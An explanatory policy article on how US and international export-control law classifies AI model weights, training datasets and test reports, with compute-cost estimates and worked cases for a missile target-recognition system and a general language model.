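# Which AI artefacts export controls should cover: models, datasets or evaluation results

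## What are the artefacts, and how do export controls work?

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or information may go to foreign countries or foreign persons. Governments wrote them mainly for weapons and the civilian goods that help to make weapons. Their usual aim is to slow proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to states or groups that did not have it. Customs officers can inspect a machine tool at the border, but most of what an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory makes is files, which can be sent abroad electronically without a customs inspection.

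Suppose a laboratory in California wants to send a foreign partner a model, the data used to develop it and a report of its test results. Under US law, the laboratory must classify each file separately to find out which ones need a licence. Whether a file needs a licence can also depend on the destination, the partner, what the partner plans to do with it, and whether the laboratory has already put it on a public website.

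### From data to release

An AI artefact is anything produced during AI development that one party can transfer to another. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) divides the making of a model into four stages: setting its goals, preparing data, choosing a machine-learning method, and training. Testing and release come afterwards.

The first sizeable artefact is the training data, the examples from which the model learns. It may be raw (a collection of chemistry papers), labelled (the same papers, with each reaction marked as a success or a failure) or curated (only the reactions that a specialist has checked). The developers also need code for the learning procedure. Much of this code is already public because, as SIPRI notes, the basic algorithms can be used for any AI system and researchers share them widely.

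Training runs the algorithm over the data and adjusts a very large set of numbers to improve the model's answers. These numbers, called the model weights, determine how the model responds to an input. They are stored in files that a person can copy. Exporting a model usually means sending the weights, together with the fairly small amount of software that runs them.

The laboratory then tests the model it has built. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually with an answer key. One might contain four hundred chemistry questions, most of them harmless and some about toxic agents. The same benchmark works just as well on a competitor's model. An evaluation result is what a test yields for one model. It can be anything from a single score to a folder with every transcript, the prompts that got past the model's refusals, and the testers' notes on where the model is weak.

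When the laboratory releases a model, it can publish the weights for anyone to download and run, which makes the model open-weight. Or it can keep the weights on its own computers and offer access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs and receive answers. The customer then gets outputs but never holds the weights, so it is not obvious that the laboratory has exported anything.

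### The list and the licence

The US rules most likely to apply to these files are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). People often call them the dual-use rules, though they also cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones. BIS's *Part 730*, the introduction to the EAR, describes a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorism or weapons-of-mass-destruction ones.

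The laboratory first asks whether the EAR apply. BIS's *Part 734* sets their scope, which covers every item in the United States and every item of US origin wherever it is, with some exclusions. The EAR also cover foreign products with enough US content. For example, foreign software that incorporates controlled US software is covered if the US share exceeds 25 per cent of the value, or 10 per cent for a small group of destinations. For some items, any share is enough. If the EAR apply, the remaining questions determine whether the laboratory needs a licence.

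The next step is the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS's *Part 772*, the EAR's glossary, describes ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, and five groups within each: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. So 5D002, an entry for encryption software, is in category 5 (telecommunications and information security) and group D. A US rule of January 2025 created entry 4E091 for the weights of certain AI models, which put them in category 4 (computers) and group E, as technology rather than software.

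An item that falls under the EAR but matches no entry gets the designation EAR99. BIS can also place an item in a temporary series of entries, which lets it update the list quickly without first settling on a permanent entry.

A listed item does not always need a licence. Each entry carries one or more reasons for control, such as national security or nuclear nonproliferation, and a Country Chart shows which destinations need a licence for which reason. The exporter may qualify for a licence exception, which BIS's *Part 740* defines as a standing authorisation to export under stated conditions without a licence. If no exception applies, the exporter applies to BIS, which grants or refuses the licence. BIS reports that only a relatively small percentage of exports under the EAR need an application. Many items are on no list, or need a licence for only a few countries.

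### "Software", "technology" and two qualifying words

Groups D (software) and E (technology) matter most for files, and the EAR define both terms more narrowly than everyday usage. Software is a collection of one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program is a sequence of instructions that is executable by a computer or convertible into executable form. Technology is information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. It can take almost any form, including a drawing, a table, a manual or a conversation.

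The second definition covers only information that is "necessary" for making or running a product. Much information about a product does not meet that condition, and the EAR does not apply to information outside the definition of technology, whoever receives it.

Many entries are narrower still, covering only technology "required" for a listed item. BIS defines that as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance level. In its example, a product is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Manufacturing methods A, B and C together can produce a version that runs at up to 399 MHz, and adding methods D and E raises that to 400 MHz or beyond. Only D and E are "required" technology. The factory also needs A, B and C to make the controlled product, but this control doesn't cover them because they serve the uncontrolled product equally well.

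For software and components, the corresponding phrase is "specially designed", which has a two-step test. The first step catches an item if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the performance described in the entry, or if it is a part or software for use in or with a listed item. The second step releases some of those parts and software, for example if the developer made them for general purposes, with no particular product in mind. The developer must be able to show this with documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts, and cannot create them later.

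### Controls that ignore the list

An item that is on no control list can still need a licence because of what it will be used for (an end-use control) or who will use it (an end-user control). BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* cites the rule on chemical and biological weapons, which requires a licence to export any item under the EAR to any country when the exporter knows that the item will be used to design, produce or stockpile such weapons. The chemistry model might match no entry on a list, and the laboratory could normally send it to most places without a licence, but it needs one if it knows that the buyer is working on nerve agents.

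BIS also publishes lists of people and organisations. The best known is the Entity List, which names parties that BIS reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Restrictions on exports to them can cover even EAR99 items. A separate list names military end users, but BIS warns that it is incomplete and that exporters must do their own checking. Some rules also apply directly to US persons. For example, an American engineer who supports a foreign missile programme may need a licence even if the engineer supplies no items subject to the EAR.

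All of these rules depend on what the exporter knows or on a name in a public list. BIS can also require a licence without relying on either, by notifying a company individually that a specified export poses an unacceptable risk of going to one of the uses of concern. Practitioners call this notice an is-informed letter. BIS need not publish a rule to send one, and a competitor with a similar product may not receive one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive of June 2026 that also applied to a single company, the AI developer Anthropic, which suddenly needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person.

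### What counts as an export

Emailing a file abroad is an export, and sharing it inside a US laboratory can be one too. Under the EAR, a company that releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States makes a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting the person see a screen or talking with them can count as a release. The rule covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that machines execute. It also excludes releases to US permanent residents and "protected individuals", according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. Giving other foreign researchers access to a shared folder can raise the same licensing question as a shipment abroad.

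The EAR are less strict about storage. Sending or storing unclassified technology and software across borders does not count as an export if the company uses end-to-end encryption that meets an approved standard and does not deliberately store the files in certain countries. Who holds the key then matters more than the server's location. If the file would need a licence, sharing its password needs a comparable authorisation when the sender knows that this will release the contents.

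Export controls are harder to enforce on electronic transfers than on physical ones. According to SIPRI, authorities see far less of an electronic transfer and have to rely on audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Some companies and researchers may also not realise that they are exporters.

### The published exclusion

The exclusion with the largest consequences for AI covers published material. The EAR do not apply to unclassified technology or software once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), gives libraries, open conferences and public websites as examples. It also includes a manuscript or computer-readable dataset that a researcher submits to a journal, provided the researcher intends it to become public if the journal accepts it. A neighbouring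 provision exempts technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish.

A laboratory needs a licence or an exception to email a listed file to one trusted partner under a confidentiality agreement, but if it posts the same file for anyone to download, the exclusion for published information generally takes the file out of the EAR. The general test does not depend on how dangerous the file is. The reasoning is that requiring a licence for information anyone can already get would burden researchers and stop nobody. That is sensible for a textbook, but harder to defend for a file that nobody outside the laboratory had until it was posted.

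The exclusion has exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets extra conditions. Files posted online also stay under the EAR if a computer-controlled machine tool or a 3D printer can use them directly to produce a firearm or its frame or receiver. In both cases the government decided that publication alone should not exempt a particular kind of file, and anyone who wants to control published AI artefacts could cite these exceptions as precedent.

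### Arms rules and the international lists

The State Department controls some military items under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the defence articles and services on the US Munitions List. Items under the department's exclusive control are outside the EAR, so the laboratory first has to determine which regulations govern a file.

| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
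| Agency | Commerce Department | State Department |
| List | Commerce Control List | US Munitions List |
| Controlled information | "Technology" | "Technical data" |
| Exclusion for public material | "Published": open to the public without restriction, including on websites | "Public domain": public through channels that the rules enumerate |
| Country that counts in a deemed export | The person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Every citizenship held, past or present, and any permanent residency |

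The last two rows cause the most trouble in practice. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an article in an online law and policy journal, warns that information can be "published" under the EAR and still fail the narrower ITAR test. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its staff, shows how far the regimes diverge on nationality, since a researcher born in one country and now a citizen of another may count under the ITAR as a national of both. According to Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, the ITAR definition of technical data excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, and basic marketing information about what a defence article does.

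Other countries run their own systems, and the lists resemble one another because governments negotiate much of their content together. They negotiate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of about forty states that includes the United States and most of Europe but not China. It succeeded COCOM, the Western committee that restricted trade with the communist bloc until 1994. The Arrangement issues no licences. Its members agree on a munitions list and a dual-use list, and each member then writes the entries into national law and interprets them for itself. SIPRI finds that states differ in how strictly they read "specially designed", and that many are unclear about how the shared standards apply to algorithms, training data and models. Members also keep catch-all controls for unlisted items. According to SIPRI, these cover nuclear,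 chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo.

### The dispute

People who agree on what the law says still disagree about which artefacts it should cover. Some would control the weights, because whoever holds them can run and alter the model without its developer's consent. Just Security accepts that danger but argues that a foreign user with ordinary access may get controlled information out of a model without having the weights, so the agencies should also attend to outputs. Others focus on the training data. Still others would leave most AI files uncontrolled and instead control dangerous end uses and the hardware that trains and runs models. SIPRI partly supports this last group. It warns that controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable data and models without seriously disrupting AI development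 and trade, and it asks states to specify which end uses should require a licence, though it would also consider new list entries for a few sensitive applications such as facial recognition. People propose sharing test results more often than any other artefact, as a confidence-building measure, which is a step rivals take to reduce mistrust and the risk of conflict. But a report detailed enough to reassure a rival may also reveal which prompts defeat the model's safeguards.

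## What does a recipient gain from weights, data or test results?

A foreign laboratory gains from a file whatever the file lets it do that it could not easily do before. This depends on the file and on what the laboratory already has. For example, a huge collection of training text is valuable to a company with a large computing cluster but close to useless to a group with a few laptops.

Five questions make it easier to compare artefacts:

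1. What does the artefact enable by itself?
2. What else does the recipient need, such as computing power, skill or physical materials?
3. Can the sender recall the artefact once someone has copied it?
4. Are substitutes already available?
5. What research or trade does a restriction sacrifice?

The list organises arguments found in the literature on AI risk. It is not an official standard.

Most of the literature on the question about substitutes comes from the debate over open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as the risk that an open release adds to what closed models and other technologies already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) offers a procedure for estimating it, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out the steps. The assessor specifies the threat, analyses the risk and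 then the defences that would exist without open models, gives evidence of the risk the release adds, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties. *On the Societal Impact* found a low marginal risk for one kind of misuse and a considerable one for another, so a single verdict on a model's weights can mislead. It also says that the procedure does not weigh the benefits of a release or what is lost by withholding a model, so the last question on the list remains open.

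Comparing each model only with what already exists can make every step look small even as the steps add up. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and warns that it could end with the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology.

Weights, datasets and test results are nearly equally hard to recall once shared, because a government can revoke a licence but can't pull back the copies. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He adds that ordinary training already scatters many copies and intermediate versions across different chips, and that nobody has worked out how to prove to another state that every copy is gone. If a developer shares weights with a small group, the authorities might stop further spread, but they would struggle to verify that they had. A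 dataset or a test report is at least as easy to copy. The difficulty of recall is therefore mostly a reason to treat files differently from hosted access, which a provider can switch off, and it helps little in ranking one file against another.

### A large general model

As an example, a dense language model could have 10¹² (one trillion) parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one.

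Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the usual way to estimate the computing cost. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter for each training token. If the developer trains this model on 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens, the total is:

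6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ operations

US rule-makers have used the same figure as a legal threshold. Using the finished model needs only the forward pass, so generating a million tokens, several novels' worth of text, takes:

2 × 10¹² × 10⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations

Generating a million tokens takes about one fifty-millionth of the computing used to train the model. A recipient would have to generate about fifty trillion tokens to use as much computing as the developer did in training.

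A recipient of the weights can skip the 10²⁶ operations of training and needs far fewer chips. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, for training, but only a single cluster of a few GPUs to run. The recipient can also adapt the weights to a new purpose with further training, which usually takes much less computing than the original run.

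A recipient that gets only the data must still pay for the training, and it needs engineers who can keep a very large training run working. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that computing power alone does not guarantee a powerful model. Yet computing power can be a tighter limit than data, even for a government-backed project. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 519-billion-parameter model, funded by the South Korean government, whose developers had a fixed computing budget and so had to trade the size of the model against the number of training tokens. More text would not have loosened that limit, though better text might have helped.

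A recipient who gets only the scores learns what is possible and which model is worth buying, stealing or distilling (training a copy on the model's outputs), but does not get a model. This can save a rival from spending its budget on the wrong target. But Barnett finds it hard to translate benchmark results into a level of risk, because benchmarks often miss important capabilities. A foreign intelligence service reading the same scores would have the same difficulty.

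The dense model keeps the arithmetic simple, but many current models are sparse and use only some of their parameters for each token. The same multipliers work for sparse models if one counts only the active parameters, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion of them, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). A million tokens would therefore take about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, a tenth of the figure for the dense model, even though K3 has nearly three times as many parameters. The recipient would still need a machine that can hold all the parameters in memory, including the inactive ones, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

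K3 also affects the value of other developers' weights. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places K3 close to the leading models on popular benchmarks at its release. Anyone who can download it gains little from the controlled weights of a weaker general model, however much its developer spent on training. This is less certain for a particular dangerous task, which popular benchmarks may not measure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also states that a model adds little risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible, but finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with those alternatives.

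### A small specialised model

In some fields, training takes little computing but the examples are hard to get. Pilz and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a millionth of the total for the trillion-parameter model. They warn that a specialised model of how viral proteins interact with a host could significantly aid the development of biological weapons without needing much computing. They also note that high-quality data is crucial to performance in many specialised fields.

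Suppose a laboratory trains a protein model with 10⁸ parameters on 10¹⁰ tokens, counting repeated passes over the same data. The two models compare as follows.

| | Large general model | Small specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10¹² | 10⁸ |
| Training tokens | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ |
| Operations to train | 10²⁶ | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Operations to process a million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
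| Main obstacle for a newcomer | Computing power | Labelled examples |

Training the small model from scratch takes no more computing than generating three million tokens with the large one. A university has enough computing to do that many times over, but it may lack the labels, such as laboratory measurements of what thousands of protein variants do. Each measurement took a specialist time and materials to produce. Labels can also be the missing input for target recognition. A state may have plenty of chips but no labelled radar images of a rival's vehicles, because it could collect them only by getting sensors close enough to the vehicles.

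In this case the data can be more valuable than the weights. A recipient of the data can train the model at trivial cost, then retrain it with a newer method or combine the examples with its own. A recipient of the weights gets a finished model that works for the task its developer chose, but usually can't reconstruct the full set of examples from the model.

The reversal is only partial. A recipient of the large model's dataset may never be able to afford the training run, so the weights are far more useful. With the small model, either file gives the recipient a working system within days, and the dataset lets them do somewhat more. A government worried about a small model would therefore have to consider both files, because a recipient without the weights could train a replacement from the dataset, and one without the dataset could still use the published weights.

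### The scarce input

A recipient's gain from an artefact is the difference between the lowest cost of obtaining a capability without it and the lowest cost with it. Weights save the most for a recipient that lacks computing power, and data saves the most for one that lacks examples. If a good substitute is free to download, the cost without the artefact is already close to zero, so the artefact saves little.

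Skill can also be scarce. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025 and found that some developers needed far less computing power than others to reach the same benchmark score. Even two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in efficiency. For a developer that already has chips and data, a description of the more efficient method might be worth more than another company's ageing weights. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that once critical algorithmic insights or weights reach malicious actors or the public, it becomes very hard to prevent their use.

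Test results are less often the most useful of the three to a recipient, but they can be. Someone with an ordinary account on a hosted model can already use it, and may lack only the prompts that defeat its safeguards. That person would get those prompts from a detailed test report but gain nothing from a table of scores.

Weights, data and test results cannot remove every obstacle to misuse. A group with excellent instructions for making a pathogen still needs equipment and biological material. Pilz and colleagues suggest that controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop some misuse even where the knowledge is widely available.

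A control list has to rank artefacts without considering who receives them, which is awkward because an artefact's value depends on what the recipient lacks. The same weights could be redundant for a leading Chinese developer and transformative for a small armed group that has never trained a model. Destination rules and end-use controls can account for some of that difference, but only if the licensing officer knows what the recipient already has.

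How much a restriction disrupts research also depends on the artefact. Controls on a general dataset that thousands of researchers use would disrupt a lot of work, and would deny little to a recipient that has other text. A rare biological dataset has fewer users, but they may include people working on treatments. Restricting weights would hinder research too, because open release, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, lets independent researchers scrutinise models they could never afford to train.

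### Cheaper training changes the ranking

The cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues model this with two conversions. Hardware turns dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the investment in dollars, *f*ₕ gives the number of operations it buys, and *f*ₐ gives the performance, *p*, that those operations achieve. Both functions improve over time.

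The main example is ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Training a system to classify the pictures with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The number of operations AI chips could perform per dollar was doubling about every two years, and better algorithms were halving the number required about every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost roughly 160-fold over four years, not far from the observed fall of at least 200-fold.

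Pilz and colleagues describe two consequences. More actors can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each actor gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect). Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. The largest investor reaches that level first. Later a mid-sized company can train a model with the ability, and eventually an individual can. By then the largest investor has developed a more capable model, and it may widen its lead by spending more and keeping its methods secret.

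The lead from greater computing power shrinks as accuracy on a task nears its ceiling, because others can catch up. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra computing barely improves it. If recognising a particular class of vehicle has a similar ceiling, a state with modest computing power could match a leader once it had the images.

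Publishing weights skips the whole sequence, because an individual gets the ability on the same day as a mid-sized company. The weights of a fixed model lose value with age, because they save the recipient the computing needed to train an equivalent model, and that amount is falling. The rate is very uncertain. Barnett reports estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. After three years at the slow rate, matching the trillion-parameter model would still take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is out of reach for most organisations. At the fast rate it would take about 5 × 10²⁰, only a few times as much as AlphaFold took. A control on those weights might therefore still be worth keeping at the slow rate but pointless at the fast one.

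The evidence on who benefits is mixed. Mertens and colleagues found that the computing needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, fell 50-fold among major developers over the roughly two years they studied. The score was 15 per cent after correcting for guesses. The fall was almost 8,000-fold when they included smaller developers, though they mention that result only in passing. At the frontier, however, computing explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance, and the training computation of the top models had grown nearly 5,000-fold. Their data stop in March 2025, so they do not cover the current generation of models.

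Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, are more sceptical about the gains for small developers. An earlier estimate put the improvement in algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known innovations from a small language model to measure each one's contribution, and could account for less than 10-fold. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold at small scale. Much of the remainder came from changes that help more as the training run grows. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, was about 8 times as efficient as its predecessor at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one. On this account, a developer with little computing power gains much less from published research than the 22,000-fold estimate implies.

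These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested network designs and training recipes. Mertens and colleagues measured everything that lets a model reach a score with less computing, and they name high-quality datasets and teacher models among the possible causes. Their formula counts only a model's own parameters and training tokens, so it would leave out the computing used to train a larger model that served as its teacher. Some small models may therefore have needed little computing because their developers received a valuable artefact from someone else. If so, access to data and to other models' outputs is more important than the fall in measured computing suggests.

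A chip shortage may also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that past progress has favoured large training runs, but suggests that developers who face long-term limits on computing might find algorithms that make better use of small runs. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 may be an example. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that technical commentators credited its low cost partly to engineering ingenuity under US chip controls.

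As computing becomes less scarce, data tends to move up the ranking. A measurement of how a protein behaves stays true, and each fall in training costs lets more people use it. A recipient that copies a dataset today but can't afford to train on it may be able to in five years, and no one can take the copy back. However, Pilz and colleagues point out that algorithms also learn to do more with fewer examples, so a dataset's rarity can come to matter less. Scores go out of date fastest because they describe one model, which a successor soon replaces.

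A control on weights therefore mainly delays the spread of a capability. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to build defences, for example by using the most advanced models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker one helped to design. They conclude that governments may have to limit the spread of such capabilities. If a model is cheap to train and its training data are freely available, a limit on its weights would not be effective for long.

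## How do current control lists classify a model, a dataset and a test report?

US law classifies a file by whether it is public, whether a list entry describes it, and how closely it is connected to another product that an entry describes. How much a recipient would gain from the file has little effect on its classification. For example, a few thousand labelled pictures of tanks can need a licence for almost any destination, while a general-purpose model that cost far more to make may match almost nothing on the list.

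### The order of the questions

An export lawyer with an unfamiliar file would ask roughly the following:

1. Does the US Munitions List cover the file, or the product that the file belongs to? If so, the State Department's ITAR apply.
2. Is the file public, or on its way to publication?
3. Does an entry on the Commerce Control List name it?
4. If it is software, did its developer specially design or modify it for a listed item?
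5. If it is technology, is it "required" for a listed item?
6. If none of this applies, does the recipient or the intended use call for a licence anyway?

An end-use control can cover an unlisted item only if the item is subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and a published file is not. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore can't use an ordinary end-use control to require a licence for a published model, even when the recipient is a missile factory. BIS's separate rules on US persons still apply, so an American engineer who helps a foreign missile programme adapt a downloaded model may need a licence for that help.

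To answer questions 4 and 5, the lawyer must tell software from technology, which is hard for weights. Software consists of instructions, whereas weights are numbers that do nothing until a program loads them. That makes them look more like information, and BIS treated them as technology in entry 4E091. SIPRI leaves both possibilities open. It notes that the Wassenaar definition of technical data includes models, formulae and tables as examples, and so could conceivably cover algorithms, training data and trained models. A dataset is easier to classify because pictures and labels are not instructions to a computer. A test report is also easier, unless the testers attach the scripts that ran the tests.

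A laboratory that is unsure how to classify an item can ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion, and can ask the State Department to rule on whether the item falls under the ITAR. But BIS warns that its classification does not settle whether an item is subject to the EAR. The State Department could still find that a file is a defence article after BIS has given it a classification.

### How close a connection is close enough?

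Both tests depend on the phrase "peculiarly responsible", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) illustrates with a garage-door opener. One entry on the Commerce Control List covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges by electrical means. A garage-door opener sends an encoded signal that makes another device act, so somebody could use one to set off a bomb. The entry doesn't cover it, because its range is short and its encoding is fairly simple, but does cover a transmitter with a longer range, stronger encoding and signals specific to blasting caps. BIS looks for a direct causal link that is central or special to the controlled function, so an item isn't covered just because it is useful for that function.

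A public object-detection network is like the garage-door opener, because it could find bicycles as well as tanks. Once an engineer retrains it to pick out armoured vehicles in infrared images taken from a missile's approach angle, its properties become more like the second transmitter's.

Many entries set a numerical threshold, such as the 400 MHz in BIS's example of "required" technology, but BIS also applies the "required" test to entries that describe only a function. If an aircraft is controlled because it is "for military use", any technology peculiar to making it a military aircraft counts as "required", however minor. The test is therefore broader for AI than the 400 MHz example suggests, because the military function of a recognition system may have no agreed performance figure.

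Software with civil uses is easier to release from control than technology with civil uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) releases software from "specially designed" if the developer knew from the start that it would serve both listed and ordinary products and has the documents to show it. "Required" technology has no matching release. BIS accepts that different products may share such technology, but its *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774—General Technology and Software Notes* keeps the technology under control even when it also applies to a product controlled at a lower level. A company with a genuine civil market would therefore often prefer its weights to count as software. However, "specially designed" initially covers any software for use in or with a specifically listed item, so the company would then have to show that its weights qualify for release.

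### Looking for intent at each stage

Kolja Brockmann, a senior researcher at SIPRI, suggests that exporters apply these tests to AI by looking back through the stages of development for signs of what the finished system was meant to do.

The basic learning algorithm is necessary for training, but it has so many uses that it usually fails the "required" test, even when the finished model that uses it is controlled. It is like methods A, B and C in BIS's 400 MHz example.

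Data can reveal more about a model's intended use than the algorithm can. Brockmann argues that raw data enables little by itself, but developers structure it, label it, cut it down and augment it, and each of these choices reflects what they want the model to do. Labelling vehicles as "car", "lorry" and "bus" suggests a traffic count, whereas labelling the type of tank, its bearing and whether the engine is warm makes that purpose unlikely. Curated data may therefore meet the "required" test where the algorithm does not. Brockmann makes an exception for methods that learn from large unlabelled collections, where there is less curation to inspect. The choice of classifiers (the algorithms that sort inputs into categories) and the trained weights add further evidence.

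He thinks the purpose is easier to establish because many arms producers collect and label their own data or pay someone to build a proprietary dataset. He also concedes that the method does not replace an ordinary technical assessment, and that products designed for a wide range of customers can still end up in weapons.

Another difficulty is that intent is better evidence for "specially designed" than for "required". A technology is "required" because of what it contributes to the controlled performance, whatever its author intended. Conservationists might label thermal footage of trucks to catch poachers and produce a dataset that suits a missile very well. A weapons contractor might spend a year labelling pictures that turn out to be useless. Brockmann's signs would mislead in both cases. An exporter could address the legal question more directly by training the system with and without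 the dataset and comparing the results, although BIS's definition does not prescribe this experiment. Brockmann's signs seem most useful for sorting many files into those that need a specialist's attention and those that probably don't.

### An infrared target-recognition system

Suppose a US contractor builds the recognition system for a missile's seeker, the sensor in the nose that finds and follows the target. The contractor has three files, none of them public: the weights of a small neural network, a dataset of 50,000 labelled infrared images, and a test report. Suppose also that the Munitions List covers the seeker, so the ITAR apply.

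The main category to check is "technical data". According to eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, it includes information required for the design, development or production of a defence article. The rest of the definition, as given on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US trade rules, covers information required to modify a defence article, classified information about one, and software directly related to one.

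The weights are the clearest case of the three, because the contractor needs authorisation whether they are classed as technology or software. If they are technology, they are information the seeker needs in order to recognise anything, and if they are software, they relate directly to the seeker.

Starting from a public network does not change the contractor's position. The public version stays public, but under the EAR a change to an existing design creates a new item, and the same reasoning would apply here. The contractor would have a better argument if it also had a civil version of the product. The ITAR have their own definition of "specially designed", and eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed* has the same "peculiarly responsible" wording as the EAR. FindLaw, a legal reference site, reproduces a release from that definition for items developed with the knowledge that they would be used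 in both defence articles and products not on the Munitions List. If the contractor had planned from the beginning to sell the same network for border cameras, and had documents to show it, its lawyers could argue that the software is not specially designed. That argument would be hard to win for a network trained on one missile's approach angles.

The classification of **the dataset** depends on its contents. Ordinary infrared footage of a motorway, bought from a commercial supplier, would almost certainly fail the "required" test. Images of foreign tanks, taken in the seeker's wavelengths and labelled by type and range, would very probably meet it, since they account for the difference between this seeker and a heat camera. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about intermediate cases, such as images of civilian lorries labelled by angle and distance, which train much of the same skill but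 show no military vehicles.

Only part of a mixed dataset may be controlled. BIS defines "required" as covering only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions, so under the EAR the contractor could try to remove the tank data and export the motorway data. But BIS's definition does not bind the State Department, so a cautious contractor would ask before relying on it.

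The legal definition fits **the test report** worst. A headline figure, such as 94 vehicles recognised out of 100, helps nobody to build a seeker. A table showing that the system loses tanks on wet ground after their engines have cooled would help an engineer to improve it, so the table is plausibly information required for modification. But it is even more useful to an enemy tank crew trying to hide from the seeker. The part of the definition quoted above covers information for making or changing a defence article and has no separate heading for information about defeating it. The government can still bring the report under the definition by classifying it as secret, because classified information about a defence article is technical data whatever its purpose.

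### A general language model

Suppose a US company has trained a general language model designed for office work and programming, and keeps the weights private. It wants to send the weights, the training data and a test report to a partner abroad. The Munitions List does not obviously cover any of these, so the EAR apply.

For **the weights**, the company must first check 4E091. The August 2026 text of the regulations still refers to that entry, so the company would have to find out whether its model fits the description and whether BIS is enforcing the rule. If 4E091 does not apply, the model is general-purpose software in the sense of BIS's release, provided that the company kept the necessary documents. If the weights are technology instead, they are hardly peculiar to any listed product. An engineer might find the model helpful in designing a controlled radar, but he might find a textbook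 helpful too. The weights would then be EAR99 and could go to most destinations without a licence.

This answer could change if the company retrained a copy for a military customer, because that copy would need its own classification. A lawyer might also challenge it by arguing that weights able to reproduce controlled information contain that information. That argument is closely connected to the status of model outputs, which is unsettled.

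**The dataset** for such a model is mostly text from public websites. The individual pages are published, but the company's selection, filtering and labelling are not. If the whole collection is information necessary to develop an item (the model), it counts as technology and is subject to the EAR, probably as EAR99. If it is not "necessary", perhaps because any similar collection of text would do, it falls outside the definition and outside the EAR. An ordinary partner could receive the data without a licence in either case. For a partner on the Entity List, the classification could determine whether a licence is needed, since those restrictions can reach EAR99 items but not information outside the EAR.

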